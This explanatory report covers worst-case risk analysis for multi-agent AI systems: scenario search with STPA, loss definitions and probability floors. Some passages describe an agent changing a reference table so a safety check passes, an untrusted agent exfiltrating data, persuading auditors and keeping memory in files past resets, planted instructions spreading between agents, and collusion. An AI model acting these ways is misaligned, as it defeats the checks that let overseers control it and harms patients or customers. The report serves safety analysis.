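# Worst-Case Analysis of Multi-Agent AI Systems: Finding, Modelling and Mitigating Catastrophic Failures

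## What worst-case analysis means for systems of many AI agents

Worst-case analysis studies the most severe failures a system could have, how they could happen, and what would prevent them or limit the damage. Engineers do it for dams and aircraft, and governments do it for pandemics and power cuts. Systems of many AI agents add a difficulty because the agents choose their own next steps and react to one another, so the worst outcome may result from their interactions, with no single agent at fault.

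An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) run in a loop with tools. In each pass through the loop, the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools and observes the result, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error and edits again. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense.

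A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, even if nobody intended them to interact. They can be connected by a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. For example, two assistants that edit the same calendar for different employees form a multi-agent system. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, where one agent hands out sub-tasks to others. The companies were not systematically surveyed, so they may not be representative, but analysts can easily undercount multi-agent systems by overlooking the accidental ones.

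### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

The central problem is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). This is because testers who declare an agent safe mean that it was safe on the inputs they tried. When that agent is connected to others, their outputs become its inputs, and these may look nothing like what the testers tried.

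In 2011, two simple pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print textbook on Amazon above a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the price and watched it keep climbing. His account appears in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program then set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that this second seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order.

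If either price is held fixed, the other program sets one unremarkable price. When both programs run, each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and because this factor is above 1, the price grows without limit. At one round a day, the price doubles roughly every three days, and a book priced at 135 dollars passes 23 million dollars in about seven weeks. Neither program checked whether its price was too high, and such a check in either one would have stopped the spiral. The programs used fixed pricing rules and were not language-model agents, and the episode did no harm. But the fault lay in the product of two numbers held by two different companies, so nobody testing one program alone would have seen it.

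### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst-case analysis" to mean different things. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume that whatever can go wrong will, opens with the complaint that people conflate several reasons for the assumption and get confused. Three meanings matter for agents, and a hypothetical company can illustrate the differences. It runs forty purchasing agents, each of which can spend at most $5,000 a day, and a manager reviews the spending every morning.

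**The adversarial worst case** assumes that an opponent picks the inputs. For the company, this means asking whether any text in a supplier's catalogue could make the agents misspend, however rarely such text would appear by chance. The assumption is reasonable wherever someone is looking for such inputs. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading the posts. The assumption also fits an agent that works against its own reviewers, who may catch nearly every honest mistake but still miss a plan the agent chose because they would miss it.

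**The loss ceiling** is the most the system could lose from any cause. Here it is 40 × $5,000 = $200,000 a day. Calculating it requires no probabilities or theory of the attacker, but the figure is valid only if the spending limits hold. It also counts only the money spent. If the company supplies a hospital, a wrong order could do harm far beyond its price.

The **reasonable worst case** is a planning device that the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Its pandemic scenario, which has a 5–25% chance of happening over five years, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. According to the guide, the true share could be higher, so the scenario is not an upper limit. The purchasing company might plan for a day on which ten agents misread the same price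 list and waste 50,000 dollars. A director who hears that "the worst case is 50,000" and takes that as the maximum will set aside only a quarter of what one bad day could cost.

### Expected loss and maximum loss

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible have declared unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system, such as agents placing orders while nobody can stop them, that leads to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. A scenario is a causal sequence from starting conditions through a hazard to a loss.

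Let $S$ be a set of scenarios $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where scenario $s_i$ has probability $p_i$ and loss $L_i$. The expected loss is the sum of probability times loss, and the maximum loss is the largest single entry:

$$E[L] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i L_i \qquad\qquad M(S) = \max_{s_i \in S} L_i$$

Suppose the company's analyst lists three scenarios, of which at most one happens in a given month (the probabilities are as invented as the company):

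| Scenario | Probability per month | Loss in dollars | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent orders the wrong goods | 0.20 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Ten agents misread one price list for a day | 0.01 | 50,000 | 500 |
| All forty agents spend to their limit for a day | 0.0005 | 200,000 | 100 |

The expected loss is 1,000 dollars a month and the maximum is 200,000. A colleague points out that the morning review could lapse for thirty days while all forty agents overspend. This would cost 6 million dollars, and she estimates its probability at 0.00001. Including this scenario raises the expected loss by 60 dollars, or 6%, and the maximum loss by a factor of thirty.

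The worst case is the greatest harm across a set of scenarios, so it depends entirely on which scenarios the set includes. Adding a scenario can never lower this maximum, and an analyst can push it as high as she likes by imagining worse ones. If she overlooks a severe scenario, the maximum may be too low. The figure therefore means little unless the analyst also states which scenarios she considered.

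The formula for the maximum loss contains no probabilities, but people still judge probabilities when they decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to list. Those judgements are harder to criticise because nobody wrote them down. The expected loss, by contrast, is an average, which makes it a poor guide to a loss that would end the company the first time it happened. Several decision rules are intended as compromises between the maximum and the expected loss.

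### How agents fail together

To list scenarios, an analyst has to know what kinds of failure to look for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, is the broadest attempt at a taxonomy. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objective.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American convention for letting an ambulance past (pull to the right) and another on the Indian one (pull to the left), then put the two in the same traffic. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment was small, used models that are now old, and was designed to make the conventions clash, but it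 shows that two conventions can be dangerous together even if each is safe when everyone follows it.

Conflict covers failures among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Any outcome counts as conflict if another outcome would have left one agent better off and none worse off, so both war and overfishing qualify. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, the best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

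In collusion, agents cooperate at somebody else's expense. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues put the rise at about 36% in markets with two or three. The algorithms were not language models, and collusion is inferred from the margins, with no record of an agreement.

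Better models may not reduce miscoordination, conflict and collusion equally. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives differ from what people want and greater skill can make the outcome worse.

They also name seven risk factors, which are conditions that make these failures more likely. The same factor can contribute to more than one kind of failure. For example, private information can lead to mistakes between teammates as well as conflict between rivals.

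| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents act on private information | A driving agent cannot tell which convention the other car follows |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group's behaviour | One agent's error passes through many others as fact |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour undesirable behaviour | Sellers keep whichever pricing program earns most, even if it colludes |
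| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other in feedback loops | The two booksellers' price spiral |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make rigid ones that backfire | An automated deterrent retaliates after a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several models with safeguards together complete a task that each would refuse |
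| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents open new routes for attack | Planted instructions spread from agent to agent |

Some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability more than from their objectives. These include cascades, in which one agent's failure causes others to fail, and common-cause failures, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same underlying model. The distinction matters because cutting the connections between agents can stop a cascade but doesn't fix a flaw they share.

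### Who governs the agents

The same failure can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on who can stop it. Reid and colleagues therefore sort multi-agent systems into three governance tiers, according to the least common authority that binds any two of the interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. For example, the Australian telecoms company Telstra has run a trial in which agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. The owner has the great advantage of being able to inspect or shut down the whole system, but the agents can still fail. Reid and colleagues (2025) list six ways this can happen, including cascading errors, garbled communication and agents that reinforce each other's mistakes.

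In federated governance, several organisations operate under agreed rules. For example, contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, use coding agents from different makers, but all are subject to the project's licence, contribution agreement and human maintainers. Each contributor governs only their own agents, and problems between different contributors' agents are handled under the shared rules.

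Open environments have no common authority. When someone builds an agent with OpenClaw and sends it onto the web to deal with airlines and customer-service systems, nobody vouches for what it encounters there.

A system can change tier without its owner noticing. For example, an insurer's customer-service agents form a system with one owner until a customer uses an agent to contact the insurer on their behalf. The system then includes an agent that the insurer doesn't control and may not be able to identify.

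### What makes a failure catastrophic

The UK government reserves "catastrophic" for the top of its five-point impact scale, where it expects large numbers of deaths and casualties and high economic costs. Few failures of software get anywhere near that. Four features push a multi-agent failure in that direction, and a crude formula shows how they combine:

$$L \approx n \times h \times T \times (1 - q)$$

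Here $n$ is the number of agents, $h$ the harm each does per day, $T$ the number of days before someone stops them, and $q$ the share of the harm that someone can undo. For the purchasing company's lapsed review, the loss is 40 × 5,000 × 30, or the 6 million dollars above, if no one can undo any of the harm. If suppliers cancel 90% of the orders, the loss falls to 600,000 dollars.

Scale affects $n$, because companies run many copies of an agent from one specification and a single flaw can repeat across all of them. Speed raises $h$, because agents can do a lot of damage before a human reads the first alert. Irreversibility lowers $q$. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment or sent data outside an organisation, the organisation can't take it back alone, and the remedies depend on contracts and courts, which are slow. Harm beyond the owner's reach makes both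 $T$ and $q$ worse, because the owner can neither stop nor repair what happens on other people's systems. The owner may not even want to, since collusion usually benefits the owner at customers' expense.

The formula probably underestimates the worst scenarios because it assumes that harm grows linearly, whereas harm in a cascade compounds, as the booksellers' prices did.

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the taxonomy, conceded that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. There is more real-world evidence now, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

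### The order of the analysis

An analyst first identifies the losses to be avoided, which determine which failures matter, and then searches for scenarios that could cause those losses. The search produces more scenarios than anyone can study, so the analyst selects some of them. For these, the analyst models how failures spread between agents or affect many at once, and how conflict and collusion develop. The analyst then estimates probabilities, which is hard for events that have rarely or never happened.

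The next step is testing, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agents from other systems. Testers have to watch for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, because a good score may then be no evidence of safety. Testers can also check whether the method would have found a real incident, such as the July attack.

The analyst has to do this before saying which measures would prevent, contain or stop the failures, first inside one organisation and then between agents with different owners, where any remedy needs other people's consent. The work ends in a judgement, which developers increasingly present as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

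## Defining the losses and searching for scenarios

Before searching for scenarios, an analyst decides which system to search and which losses to look for. Either decision can exclude the worst scenario from the search.

A hypothetical hospital group can show how. It owns 2,000 infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins. Every pump stores a drug library, which limits how fast a nurse can run each drug. Four agents keep the library up to date:

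- The planner reads notices from drug suppliers and divides up the work.
- The rate worker edits a file of maximum pump rates, in millilitres per hour.
- The strength worker edits a file of drug strengths, in milligrams per millilitre.
- The checker reviews each file when it arrives and, once it has approved both, sends the library to the pumps overnight.

All four agents read and write files in one shared store. A pharmacist receives a summary from the checker each morning and can halt releases.

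### Drawing the boundary

The system boundary separates what the hospital group can change from what it has to take as given. The agents, the file store, the pumps and the pharmacist are inside. The drug suppliers and the company that provides the language model are outside, and the analyst assumes that anything they supply could be as bad as is plausible.

An agent that writes a file can influence any agent that reads it, but the file store is easy to leave out because people think of it only as storage. If $n$ agents can all read and write in one store, there are $n(n-1)$ one-way channels between them, which makes 12 for the hospital's four agents. The hospital's design shows only four, from the planner to each worker and from each worker to the checker, so it omits eight.

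These channels can carry both planted instructions and biased judgements. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports an experiment in which planted instructions spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones. In another experiment, biased judgements stored in a shared memory affected agents that read them later, and the experimenters found no safe level of contamination.

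An analyst can find the hidden channels by listing everything that each agent reads or writes and marking every item that one agent writes and another reads. Calendars, code repositories, ticket queues and logs often qualify. Agents can also share a dependency, such as a model or a search tool, without exchanging anything through it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. The boundary may therefore have to include systems that belong to another team.

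Analysts often count only the losses of those inside the system boundary, which is a mistake. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) draws its boundary around an AI developer and counts only the developer's losses, and it concedes that this appears to understate the stakes. A hospital that did the same would list its compensation payments but not the harm to patients. It is better to draw the boundary around what the organisation controls and then list losses for everyone the system could hurt.

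### Writing down the losses

The description of a loss should not mention a cause. "The checker approves a wrong file" is a poor entry because it directs the search to the checker before anyone has considered the pumps. The hospital's list could be:

- L1: A patient dies or is injured because of a wrong dose.
- L2: Hospitals cannot use their pumps.
- L3: Confidential records leave the hospital group.
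- L4: Staff cannot stop or reverse what the agents do.

People disagree about whether L4 belongs among the losses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes one view that losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself, and a more common view that it is a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm. If L4 is a loss, the analyst has to investigate every way staff could lose control, including the ways that leave patients unhurt. Treating it as a loss seems wise for agents, since an organisation that has lost control of them can't rely on the harm staying small.

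Some laws set a threshold for catastrophe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most capable models, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
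- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 people or a billion dollars, and the amended version largely follows California's definition.

These definitions cannot replace a list of losses. If a wrong drug library injured 100 patients in one night, the harm would exceed California's threshold for injuries, but agents that made an honest mistake while following instructions would probably not have done anything the definition lists. The phrase "single incident" is also hard to apply to systems of many agents. If copies of one agent destroyed $200,000 of property at each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue about whether there was one incident or 10,000.

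### Searching with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works back from losses to the ways a system could cause them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide for practitioners. Older methods, such as fault trees, look for components that break. Nancy Leveson's idea, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, was that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. This focus on interactions and control makes STPA well suited to multi-agent systems.

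**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The analyst has already listed the losses and now lists the hazards that could lead to them. The hospital has at least four:

- H1: The pumps hold a library that permits an unsafe dose (L1).
- H2: The pumps hold no usable library (L2).
- H3: Agents with access to confidential records can send data outside the group (L3).
- H4: The agents can release libraries while nobody is able to stop them (L1, L4).

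A pump with a bad library harms a patient only if a nurse sets a high rate. The analyst assumes that a nurse eventually will, without estimating how likely that is. For this reason, *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case method. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, so H1 becomes "the pumps must never hold a library that permits an unsafe dose".

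In step 2, the analyst maps the control structure, which shows who controls what. A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions, and a control action is a command it gives. Feedback is the information a controller receives about what it controls.

| Controller | Control actions | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Start a job; halt releases | The agents | The checker's morning summary |
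| Planner | Assign tasks | The two workers | Files and comments in the store |
| Rate worker | Write the rate file | The drug library | The strength file; the checker's comments |
| Strength worker | Write the strength file | The drug library | Suppliers' notices; the checker's comments |
| Checker | Approve a file; release the library | The pumps | Both files; suppliers' notices |

The last column already shows a weakness. The pharmacist is supposed to catch the checker's mistakes but learns about the library only from the checker.

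**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analyst considers four ways it could cause a hazard: nobody takes the action when it is needed, somebody takes it when it is dangerous, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The hospital's table contains seven control actions, which makes 28 cases to consider. Some don't apply, because approving a file has no duration. Here is one example of each type:

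| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The pharmacist does not halt releases when the library permits an unsafe dose | H1 |
| Provided | The planner tells a worker to resolve a disagreement between files without saying which file is right | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The rate worker writes the new rates before the strength worker has recorded the new strength | H1 |
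| Wrong duration | The pharmacist ends a halt before every pump has the corrected library | H1 |

At this stage the analyst does not explain why anyone would do these things or check whether a safeguard exists. Thinking about safeguards too early tempts the analyst to cross out a row that deserves attention.

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for the causes. One common cause is a wrong process model, which means the controller's picture of the situation doesn't match reality. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration registers as a touchdown, and the computer responds as it should to a touchdown, by switching off the thruster, while the spacecraft is still in the air. Scenarios can also begin with a correct command that fails to take effect. For example, the pharmacist may halt a release that some pumps have already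 received.

The timing error in the hospital's table leads to a scenario in which no single agent makes a mistake. The dose a patient receives is the pump's rate multiplied by the drug's strength, and for one drug the safe maximum is 10 milligrams an hour. The old solution contains 1 milligram per millilitre, so the maximum rate is 10 millilitres an hour. The hospital then buys a solution five times as strong, so the maximum rate should fall to 2 millilitres an hour.

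1. The planner gives both workers their tasks at the same time.
2. The rate worker reads the strength file, which still contains the old value of 1, and calculates a maximum rate of 10 ÷ 1 = 10.
3. The checker multiplies the rate by the strength on file, gets 10 × 1 = 10 milligrams an hour, and approves the rate file.
4. The strength worker changes the strength to 5. The checker compares this with the supplier's notice and approves the strength file.
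5. The checker releases the library, and the pumps now permit 10 × 5 = 50 milligrams an hour, five times the safe maximum.

Every agent would pass if tested separately on the files it received. Even a test of the whole team could easily miss the problem, because nothing goes wrong if the strength worker finishes first.

Suppose the hospital fixes this by having the checker multiply the values in the two files before release and compare the result with a reference table of safe doses in the shared store. The checker now calculates 50 where the table lists 10, and reports a mismatch. The planner tells the rate worker to resolve it. Because its own file has already passed review, the rate worker concludes that the reference table is out of date and changes the 10 to 50. The checker then finds that the values match and releases the library.

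The second scenario comes from the ambiguous instruction in the table of unsafe control actions, and it needs three agents and the store. The planner asks for the files to agree without saying which one is right, the rate worker makes them agree, and the checker confirms that they do. The scenario also shows why the analyst has to repeat steps 2 to 4 after every repair. The reference table was a new shared file, and nobody had asked who could write to it.

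### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI company that uses an agent it doesn't trust to run research experiments. Monitors and human auditors watch the agent, and software resets its memory between tasks. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this setup, so Mylius could see what STPA added. He listed 18 hazards and traced one, the agent sending sensitive data out of the company, to its causes.

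Several of those causes were not technical. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the project is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that its suspicious work is harmless. A third resembles the hospital's problem, because the memory reset does not remove information the agent has left in ordinary working files. The designers thought of the files as output and did not consider that the agent could also use them as memory.

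Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured search may miss. This is plausible, but the earlier safety case was never meant to be exhaustive, and nobody spent the same time applying another method to the same system. The best evidence he cites of STPA's practical value is a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. They judged in hindsight that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

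Barrett and colleagues used STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They considered a human controlling a process that contains an AI, and examined the human's decisions, the process, the commands and the feedback in turn. They suggest that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to overcome, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. They also stress that control can weaken long before anything goes wrong, as staff grow complacent or their understanding of the system falls out of date. They produced a table of prompts for other analysts, but excluded interactions between agents, so the table is of limited help with the hospital's two scenarios.

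In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues compared STPA with two related methods on a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could arrive after the damage was done, because approval takes too long or the warning is stuck in a queue. One of the other methods, STECA, checks written plans for missing responsibilities. With it, they found that AI developers' published frameworks identify someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can cut it back.

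The third method, FRAM, looks for ordinary variations in people's work that add up to something dangerous. At the coding company, staff might allow more exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more code. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. STPA can easily overlook this because no single command is unsafe. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't suit an agent that is working against its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any company has these problems.

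### Other ways of searching

Probabilistic risk assessment, which began in the nuclear and aerospace industries, breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the method assumes engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for language models.

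*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of component failures with aspect-oriented hazard analysis. The analyst goes through four groups of aspects: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the analyst considers how it might limit or combine with the others, and what could go wrong if the system were very good or very bad at it. The analyst also traces causes forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system.

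In the hospital example, this would draw attention to an affordance, the rate worker's permission to edit the reference table. It would also show that greater skill can be dangerous, since a less capable worker might not have thought to edit the table. The order in which two agents write their files would be harder to find, because it is not an aspect of either agent. An analyst might still find it by tracing backwards from an overdose, but nothing in the four groups would prompt them to look for it.

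A checklist is quicker. In 2025, Reid and colleagues listed six failure modes for agents with a single owner, and each suggests something to investigate at the hospital.

| Failure mode | What happens | What to ask at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Other agents build on one agent's error | What if the planner misreads a decimal point in a notice? |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Agents misread or lose part of a message | Do both workers mean the same thing by "updated"? |
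| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a weakness | Would the checker misread the same label as the worker? |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | Does the checker see the workers' conclusions before reaching its own? |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | Does the rate worker know that the strength is about to change? |
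| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the group's expense | What if the hospital scores the planner on speed and the checker on errors caught? |

The fifth question leads almost directly to the timing scenario. Checklists work well when somebody has seen or imagined a similar failure before. This one was designed to focus on unreliable agents and barely covers agents that deceive people. The 2026 version by Reid and colleagues sorts failures among agents with one owner into miscoordination and the spread of errors, sensitive data or malicious instructions. It omits failures that a single agent could have by itself, so analysts need to search for those separately.

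Security specialists start with an attacker. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, used a generative model to propose about 1,700 threats, which a certified specialist in agents reviewed. Their catalogue contains 193 main threats in nine categories, including poisoned memory and misplaced trust between agents. In one that applies directly to the hospital, a screen may show a human a single harmless-sounding step to approve, such as "update the drug library", while several agents carry out a chain of actions that nobody sees as a whole.

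Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 security frameworks against the catalogue. The best one, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covered 65.3% of it. They also claim that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is impossible if they measured coverage the same way in both cases, so the exact scores may be unreliable. Their general finding that existing frameworks omit many of these threats is more credible. For a worst-case search, the main weakness of a catalogue like this is its focus on attackers. The hospital's two scenarios need no attacker, so an analyst who focuses on what an intruder would do may miss them.

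Incident records describe events that really happened, including some that few people would have imagined, such as the two booksellers' programs driving up the price of a textbook. Analysts can also use them to correct an existing analysis, by checking whether the causes of a real incident appear in the control structure. But the records can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and they omit many events that have. In 2025, Reid and colleagues observed that organisations have reputational reasons not to publicise failures of their agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described the evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems as limited. The attack on Hugging Face later added a detailed case, but one case is little evidence of how common such failures are.

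No method found everything at the hospital, and the methods miss different things. An analyst who can map a system's controllers can sensibly start with STPA, using the six failure modes as prompts and a security catalogue for hostile inputs. If nobody can draw the control structure, as in an open environment, the analyst may have only aspects and incidents to work with.

### Signs that a search is incomplete

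Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazards. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different lists. Analysts therefore can't prove that their search is finished, though they can often tell when it has missed something.

The simplest check is to trace each loss to its scenarios. The hospital's analysis fails this check because all four unsafe control actions in the table lead to H1. Nobody has yet investigated how the pumps could end up without a library, how records could leak or how staff could lose control of the agents. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed structure for writing scenarios, partly to help reviewers find such gaps. An analysis may also be incomplete if a shared file appears in no scenario or if every scenario attributes the failure to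 a single agent.

It also helps to keep a record of rejected scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues published their decisions to drop two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was only a matter of ordinary software quality management. A reader who thinks the safeguards are weaker than assumed can restore the first pattern.

A second analyst provides a rough estimate of what is missing. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same arithmetic works for scenarios. If one analyst finds $a$ scenarios, another finds $b$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

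$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose one of the hospital's analysts finds 20 scenarios and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are missing.

The estimate assumes that the analysts search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. Analysts with the same training notice the same things, even more so if they use the same language model to suggest scenarios. If the hospital's analysts had 14 scenarios in common, the formula would give a total of about 21, the number they had already found, and the search would look complete. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to generate candidates and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such AI-assisted tools and found other ways they can mislead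 analysts, including a doctored system description that steers the whole analysis. The estimate of five missing scenarios is therefore best read as a minimum, and those that neither analyst would think of are probably among the most important.

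## Choosing which scenarios to analyse

A thorough search produces more scenarios than anyone can study in detail. The hospital's analysts found 25 for a system of only four agents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sorted AI-assisted cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, which gave 560 combinations to choose from.

Once a scenario is dropped from an analysis, it cannot affect the result. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, suspect that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a company compare two safeguards, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues also found no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough, so analysts have to defend their choice in some other way.

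### Shortening the list

To shorten their list, Murray and colleagues first looked at which attacks had been common and removed unrealistic combinations, such as amateur hackers attacking a well-guarded defence target. They then favoured scenarios in which AI would make attacks more skilled, more numerous or possible for the first time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, keeps a scenario only if AI is likely to make a noticeable difference.

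Murray and colleagues' method suits cyberattacks, which have a long record, but it transfers poorly to agents that fail by accident, because every combination includes an attacker. They don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time.

Grouping similar scenarios loses less information than deleting them. Reactor analysts put accident sequences into one family if the sequences begin similarly, provoke a similar response from the plant and end in a similar state, according to Enercon's *Use of PRA to Support Selection of Licensing Basis Events for Advanced Reactors*. The analysts then add up the members' frequencies.

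At the hospital, the rate worker might read the strength file before another agent updates it, work from an old saved copy, or rely on last month's notice. These scenarios form one family because in each of them an agent acts on out-of-date information, the checker misses the error, and the pumps receive an unsafe library. If their chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year, the family's chance is about 1 in 500 a year. The analyst can model only the worst scenario and use it to represent all three. If no single safeguard would stop every scenario in the family, the family is probably too broad.

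The most dramatic scenarios may not be the worst. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a training card for British defence staff, says that a senior commander who trusts a false recommendation from an AI system could do far greater ethical damage than any single action by an autonomous weapon.

### The reasonable worst case

British planners write one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. They then estimate its impact and its likelihood over the next five years, as the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) explains. In the national register, the window is two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because they change faster.

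A scenario also has to clear a plausibility floor, a probability below which planners ignore it. In 2014 and 2016 the floor was a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. In 2019 it was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. The two floors are close when converted to annual probabilities, about 1 in 100,000 for the first and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 for the second.

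The purchasing company from earlier can apply the older floor to its worst scenario, in which the morning review lapses for thirty days while all forty agents overspend. The estimated probability of 0.00001 a month comes to 0.0006 over sixty months, or about 1 in 1,700, so the scenario stays on the list.

A probability floor can mislead in two ways. First, an analyst can push any scenario below it by describing the scenario more narrowly. For example, a failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance can drop out of the analysis if she splits it into five variants with a 1 in 50,000 chance each. She should therefore group related scenarios before applying the floor. Second, many organisations may run copies of the same agents. If 10,000 companies each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach every year, each can reasonably ignore it, yet there will be about one breach a decade among them.

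A government method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also excludes risks if there is too little evidence to assess them. This rule is dangerous for new technologies because there is little evidence about them yet.

The Covid-19 pandemic showed what can go wrong when planners use one scenario to represent many. In 2019 the UK government had two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and a new disease that would kill 200. Planners assumed influenza could represent every pandemic, and based the other scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. They had no scenario for a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls this a fundamental error, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made such a pandemic foreseeable.

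The two scenarios also differed in their assumptions about safeguards. The influenza figures left out countermeasures, whereas the figures for the new disease were based on contact tracing bringing it under control. The estimate of 200 deaths therefore depended partly on the assumption that the response would work. An analyst of AI agents can make the same mistake by comparing a scenario in which the off switch works with one in which it doesn't.

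The Inquiry recommends several scenarios for each risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, said it did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemics. Her point is fair, but a second scenario is worth the extra work when it requires different preparations, as a pandemic coronavirus did.

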